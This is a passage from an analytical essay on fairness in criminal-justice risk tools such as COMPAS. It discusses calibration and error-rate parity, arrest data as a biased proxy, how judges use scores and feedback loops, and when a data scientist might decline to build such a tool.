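Specialists in risk assessment mostly put calibration first. They think the tool should give a judge accurate information, and the judge can then decide what to do about inequality. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and argues that unequal error rates are irrelevant to fairness. His reason is that even the best possible predictions, made without any influence from group membership, can have unequal error rates when the groups' base rates are equal.

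It is easy to discriminate with calibrated scores, though. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white people in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still refuse nearly all black applicants, including many it would have accepted had it looked at their finances. Calibration by race therefore rules out one kind of unfairness in COMPAS, but it doesn't show whether COMPAS ignored information that would have helped low-risk black defendants.

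### The case against both tests

Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather drop parity as a goal. They want to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, then apply one threshold to everybody, set by weighing the harm of detention against the harm of crime.

They use their own model of violent rearrest in Broward County to illustrate the drawbacks of parity. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, a court should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. The best way to equalise false positive rates under that trade-off is to use thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The 2018 text prints these figures in reverse, but only this order fits its explanation that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.) The court would then jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk. Much of the additional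 crime would fall on black communities, because most violent offenders know their victims.

They also dispute the incentive argument that Hardt and his co-authors made for equality of opportunity, that a group's higher error rate is a sign that the model has worse information about it. Their model ranked black defendants slightly more accurately than white defendants but still had a much higher false positive rate for black defendants. When they threw away information about black defendants, that rate fell, but it matched the white rate only when the model's scores for black defendants were barely better than random.

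In their best example, suppose police begin arresting many more black people for minor drug offences, and these people get low scores and are not arrested again. Adding 1,000 of them to ProPublica's table would cut the false positive rate for black defendants from 45% to 29%, although nobody already in the table would be treated any better and 1,000 more people would have been jailed. A falling false positive rate is therefore poor evidence that a system has become fairer.

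The single threshold is only as good as the risk estimates, and arrests may be a distorted record of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that if detention does more damage in black communities, different thresholds could be justified. In a 2023 journal version, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, they and three more co-authors, including Gaebler, broadened the criticism. They argue that the usual formal definitions of fairness tend to produce policies that are worse than an available alternative on every aim the decision-maker has. In contrast, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies demographic parity and equalised odds to a criminal justice case and argues that critics exaggerate the drawbacks of such rules.

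### Where the argument stands in 2026

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the earlier results on conflicts between fairness criteria from particular combinations to every finite checklist. It also shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group membership from a model's inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything that helps predict the outcome.

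Reich and Vijaykumar, whose work the survey describes, showed that a tool can give calibrated scores while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. But the judge would have to apply a fixed threshold mechanically, and by Chouldechova's formula, flagged defendants in the two groups would still reoffend at different rates.

Philosophers have also questioned whether any of these statistics is enough to judge COMPAS's fairness. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both have unequal error rates by race but strike people as morally different, and concludes that statistical criteria alone are inadequate.

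A more practical approach is to choose the measure based on how the tool is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive jails someone who would not have offended. Equal false negative rates may matter more for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and a doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs calibration. Broward County used COMPAS mainly for detention before trial, so on this view ProPublica picked the right measure and COMPAS failed it. The policing example is a good reason not to make equal false positive rates a target, but it does not reduce the burden on black defendants who were wrongly flagged.

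The size of that burden depends on how closely judges followed the scores. Barenstein calls this unclear for bail decisions but cites work by Bo Cowgill, who used ProPublica's data and found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between the low, medium and high categories. The labels therefore seem to have changed outcomes for at least some defendants.

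## If the bias lies in the justice system, what should a data scientist do?

A data scientist in this position should work out which event the records actually measure and how officials will use the predictions, and should be willing to turn the project down. Adjusting the model does little good if it accurately reproduces distorted records.

According to the notes to the June 2020 Linear Digressions episode on COMPAS, the scores capture biases in the justice system in a way that makes a self-fulfilling prophecy of harsher treatment for black defendants "all but guaranteed". For that to happen, arrests must misrepresent who offends, the model must learn that misrepresentation, judges must act on the scores, and their decisions must make defendants' later records worse. There is good evidence for the early steps but less for the later ones.

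### Arrests are not offences

Most risk assessment tools predict arrest, which the legal scholar Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, calls a poor proxy for crime. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) quotes a 2018 statement in which more than 100 civil rights and community groups objected that such data "primarily document the behavior and decisions of police officers and prosecutors".

Movva's evidence comes mainly from traffic and drug enforcement. In a large study of police stops across the United States, from the Stanford Open Policing Project, Pierson and colleagues found that police were more likely to stop, ticket and arrest black drivers, and needed less reason to search them than to search white drivers. Todd Hendricks, a Bay Area data scientist, discussed his work with the project's data on Linear Digressions in July 2020, though the show's notes don't include his results. Stops come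 before arrests, so these data show some police decisions that are missing from arrest records.

Arrest records leave a lot unknown. In an invented example, two districts have 1,000 residents each, and in a year the police arrest 80 people in district A and 40 in district B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| If policing is unequal | 200 offenders, 40% caught | 200 offenders, 20% caught |
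| If offending is unequal | 200 offenders, 40% caught | 100 offenders, 40% caught |
| Arrests in either case | 80 | 40 |

A model trained on these arrests estimates the risk at 8% in A and 4% in B, whichever explanation is true. It looks well calibrated either way, because the analyst checks it against more arrest data. Someone who knew the share of offenders caught in each district could correct the figures, but Mayson points out that we generally don't know true offending rates. She argues that adjusting the data without them only replaces the record with a version the analyst prefers.

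The Broward County data have the same limitation. They show a gap in arrests, but not how much of it comes from policing and how much from offending. The evidence on stops and drugs makes it likely that policing accounts for part of the gap, and probably for more of it when a tool counts minor offences.

Predicting only violent crime would avoid some of this, but Movva and Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, both note that violence is so rare that a tool can be "accurate" by labeling everyone low risk. Their objection applies to yes-or-no predictions, but a score can still usefully separate a 10% risk from a 1% risk.

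### What judges do with a score

Suppose a high-risk flag raises any defendant's chance of detention by 10 percentage points. According to ProPublica, COMPAS flagged 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants, so the flags would widen the racial gap in detention by 2.4 points. The flags would not affect the gap if judges ignored them.

Real judges seem to fall somewhere in between. Megan Stevenson found that in Kentucky, where risk assessment was a mandatory part of bail decisions, judges did not always use the scores, and those who did used them differently. Movva adds that many judges change how they use a tool over time. Cowgill's finding from Broward County suggests that scores can still affect decisions, but the effect varies too much from judge to judge for "all but guaranteed" to be right.

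Discretion can also make matters worse. Movva worries that a judge may cite the score only when it supports what they already wanted to do. A judge who followed high scores for black defendants but overruled them for white defendants would detain the two groups unequally even if the tool's error rates were equal.

### From detention to a longer record

The prophecy is self-fulfilling only if detention makes later arrests or convictions more likely. Comparing detained people with released people can't show whether it does, because judges try to detain the riskier ones. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang avoided this problem by using the random assignment of judges.

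Suppose a strict judge detains 60 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one detains 40. Defendants are assigned to judges at random, so the two groups should be alike. If the strict judge's defendants end up with four more convictions per 100, detaining 20 extra people led to four extra convictions, or one for every five extra people detained. The method assumes that the judge's strictness affects convictions only through detention. Malone and Jaffe explained the same technique, called instrumental variables, in an episode they re-released in July 2019. Their example was a study that used rainfall to measure how much Tea Party protests influenced lawmakers.

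According to Movva, this study and one of New York City by Leslie and Pope show that detention increases convictions and reoffending and makes later employment less likely. A conviction lengthens the defendant's criminal history at the next assessment, which is one way a high score can lead to another. The evidence on reoffending is more mixed than Movva suggests, because Dobbie and his co-authors found no net effect on future crime.

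A second route is through the model itself, if its developers retrain it on records that its earlier scores helped create. COMPAS is not automatically retrained this way. Huq describes it as a fixed equation applied to a static dataset.

Retraining could widen the gap between two groups' rearrest rates. Suppose that without any detention, 40% of one group and 30% of another would be arrested again. Courts detain a share of each group equal to its predicted rate, and being detained raises a person's risk of rearrest by 10 percentage points. After repeated retraining, the rates settle at about 44% and 33%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 11. If detention added 50 points, the rates would settle at 80% and 60%. If it added nothing, the gap would stay at 10 points, and courts would still detain more of the first group.

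Harsher treatment can therefore persist without a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the model repeats past patterns and judges follow it. The show's notes have good grounds for warning about that risk, but weaker grounds for the prophecy, because its strength depends on an effect of detention that researchers have found hard to determine.

The loop is more direct in policing, where the same department acts on the predictions and makes the arrests. It can also arise without software. Movva recounts how police in the 1990s used crime statistics to justify racial profiling, which led to more arrests of black and Latino people and then to more policing of their neighbourhoods. Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which Huq describes, used eight data points to rank people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. Race and gender were not among them, but critics objected that the list directed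 disproportionate police attention to African American men. Still, the outcome the list predicted was less exposed to the loop than "any arrest" would have been, because more patrols can easily produce more drug arrests but can't produce shootings in the same way.

In the June 2020 interview, Zach Drake, the doctoral candidate in criminology, and the hosts discussed common misconceptions about race and crime statistics, how criminologists approach prediction models, and how to think about policy changes without fully understanding cause and effect. The Linear Digressions notes list these topics but not his answers. The last topic applies directly to risk tools, because a forecast that a defendant has a 60% chance of rearrest doesn't show whether jail would lower or raise that chance.

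### Would judges be fairer without the tool?

Mayson expects that without algorithms the racial disparity would remain but become harder to see. She sees all prediction, whether by a judge or an algorithm, as a mirror held up to the past, and argues that abandoning algorithms would "discard the precise mirror for the cloudy one".

Some evidence supports her doubts about judges. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, whose work Movva cites, found that white defendants released before trial were more likely to commit misconduct than released black defendants, which suggests that judges held white defendants to a looser standard. The comparison is most informative for borderline cases, since average misconduct rates can differ between groups even when a judge applies one standard to everybody. Corbett-Davies, Goel and a co-author, whom Movva also cites, reported that the strictest judges in New York City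 were more than twice as likely to demand bail as the most lenient.

Kleinberg and a different group of co-authors reported that following an algorithm's decisions would put fewer people in jail without increasing crime. Movva objects that the researchers had to estimate whether detained people would have committed crimes if released, since nobody can observe this, and that the crime data are also suspect. Both objections are serious, but they would also apply to a claim that judges do better than algorithms.

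None of this shows that risk scores make judges fairer. The algorithm in Kleinberg's study made the decisions itself, while Kentucky's judges could overrule their tool. A court considering a tool needs to know how its judges' decisions about each group change once they see the scores.

### Advice from the show

The show's advice to practitioners is spread across more than four years of unsigned notes. The earliest advice, from April 2016, was to be aware of discrimination, especially in data science about people, but it included no guidance on what to check.

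The notes to Linear Digressions' *Data scientists* (2020) warn that choosing a metric means defining success, and that newcomers often know only a few metrics, all with real shortcomings. An article on the episode's reading list, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019), contrasts short-term quantities such as clicks, which are easy to measure, with long-term effects such as the loss of users' trust. In criminal justice, rearrest within two years is easier to count than the damage that jail does to someone's job or family, which may also take longer to appear.

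The hosts had covered a similar problem two weeks earlier, using a Google paper about website experiments. They explained that a big sale may raise revenue this week, but customers learn from repeated sales never to pay full price. A court that judged a risk tool by its first few months could similarly miss its long-term effects.

The Linear Digressions episode closest to what critics of statistical fairness ask for was about medicine. In July 2020 the hosts discussed two image-reading algorithms, one for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and one for liver cancer, and asked whether they improved patients' care. The answer in the episode notes is "not a resounding yes". Faster diagnosis may not improve care if the software rejects images that a human could have read, and an algorithm that is mostly right may fail more dramatically when it is wrong. According to the notes, data scientists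 should consider the whole context, though doing so is difficult.

Selbst and colleagues, whom Movva follows, make nearly the same point about courts. They call it a "framing trap" to judge fairness from a model's inputs and outputs when the result that matters is the judge's decision. The medical notes, however, cover whether patients in general benefit, not which patients do. Movva cites a hospital algorithm that allocated fewer resources to black patients than to equally ill white patients, a problem that an average over all patients could hide.

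The facial recognition episode moves part of the responsibility from data scientists to lawmakers. According to its notes, the technology was starting to outpace any social consensus on its acceptable use, and of the large companies using it, Microsoft was one of the first to support legislation. Improving the models can't settle which uses are acceptable. Buolamwini and Gebru found commercial face-analysis software far less accurate for black women than for white men. A developer could work on closing that gap, but the public would still have to decide whether police should scan a crowd at all. The notes present Microsoft's arguments as serious but don't specify what a law should contain.

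### What Malone has written herself

Malone's articles under her own name are better evidence of her views, and the relevant parts are about business. She argued in the Harvard Data Science Review, in an article quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value*, that the metrics data scientists learn to optimise are useless to business stakeholders "without heavy translation".

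The MIT article illustrates her point with credit card fraud. A bank handles 100 million transactions a year, of which 100,000 are fraudulent, and loses $500 on each fraud it misses. A model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate and loses $50 million. A model that is 99.8% accurate saves $16 million of that, even though each legitimate purchase it blocks costs the bank $100. It could do this by missing 35,000 frauds and wrongly blocking 165,000 purchases, for example.

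The same translation could help with fairness, because someone has to put a price on each kind of mistake. But the $100 is the bank's estimate of its own loss. If most of the 165,000 blocked purchases belonged to one group of customers, the total would be the same and nobody reading it would notice. An analyst is even less likely to be translating for a defendant than for a customer. Malone's quoted sentence is about communicating with a business, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a position on discrimination.

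*The Care and Feeding of Data Scientists* (D'Agostino and Malone, 2019), her 54-page guide for people who run data science teams, has a similar focus, and its closing chapter does not mention fairness. Neither does a blog post of the same name (gentimouton, 2019), which summarises the guide's advice on team structure, hiring, projects and careers. The summary's closest advice to fairness is on hiring, where it recommends a diverse interview panel, keeping feedback private until the interviewers meet, and having the highest-status interviewer speak last. These are sensible protections against groupthink in human decisions. But its example of a good team target is a higher click-through rate, one of the short-term metrics that the article on the show's 2020 reading list warns about.

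### When to decline

Mayson, Huq and Movva ask for more than awareness and context. Mayson argues that if the risk that matters is serious crime and no data fairly represent it, there is no basis for predicting it, and "any arrest" is not an acceptable substitute just because it is easier to measure. If the data are fair, she would keep the prediction but change the response, offering support where possible instead of restraint. For example, helping someone get to court does much less harm than jailing them if they would have appeared anyway.

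Huq would judge a tool by its long-term effect on racial stratification, and in particular by the net burden it places on a racial minority. That burden includes harms that don't appear in any table of predictions and outcomes, such as what children suffer when they are separated from a jailed parent. This measure is better than any error rate at capturing what matters, but it is much harder to calculate, and a developer could do so before launch only by making strong assumptions about how judges will behave.

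Movva goes furthest and considers pretrial risk tools unethical. He thinks data scientists should study the people with power instead. Barabas and colleagues tried this by building a model that scores judges on how likely they are to impose unaffordable bail without due process. They meant it mainly as a thought experiment. They also found that detailed data on judges' decisions were very hard to get.

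The notes to the fairness episodes never raise the possibility of refusing to build a tool. Mayson's argument comes closest to a test for when to refuse. A data scientist should decline if the only outcome available to predict is arrest for any offence and a high score is likely to lead to jail, because the distortion in the arrest record would then deprive people of their liberty. Declining leaves the decision with judges whose own record is poor, which is a good reason to also follow Movva's proposal and use the same skills to measure what judges do.
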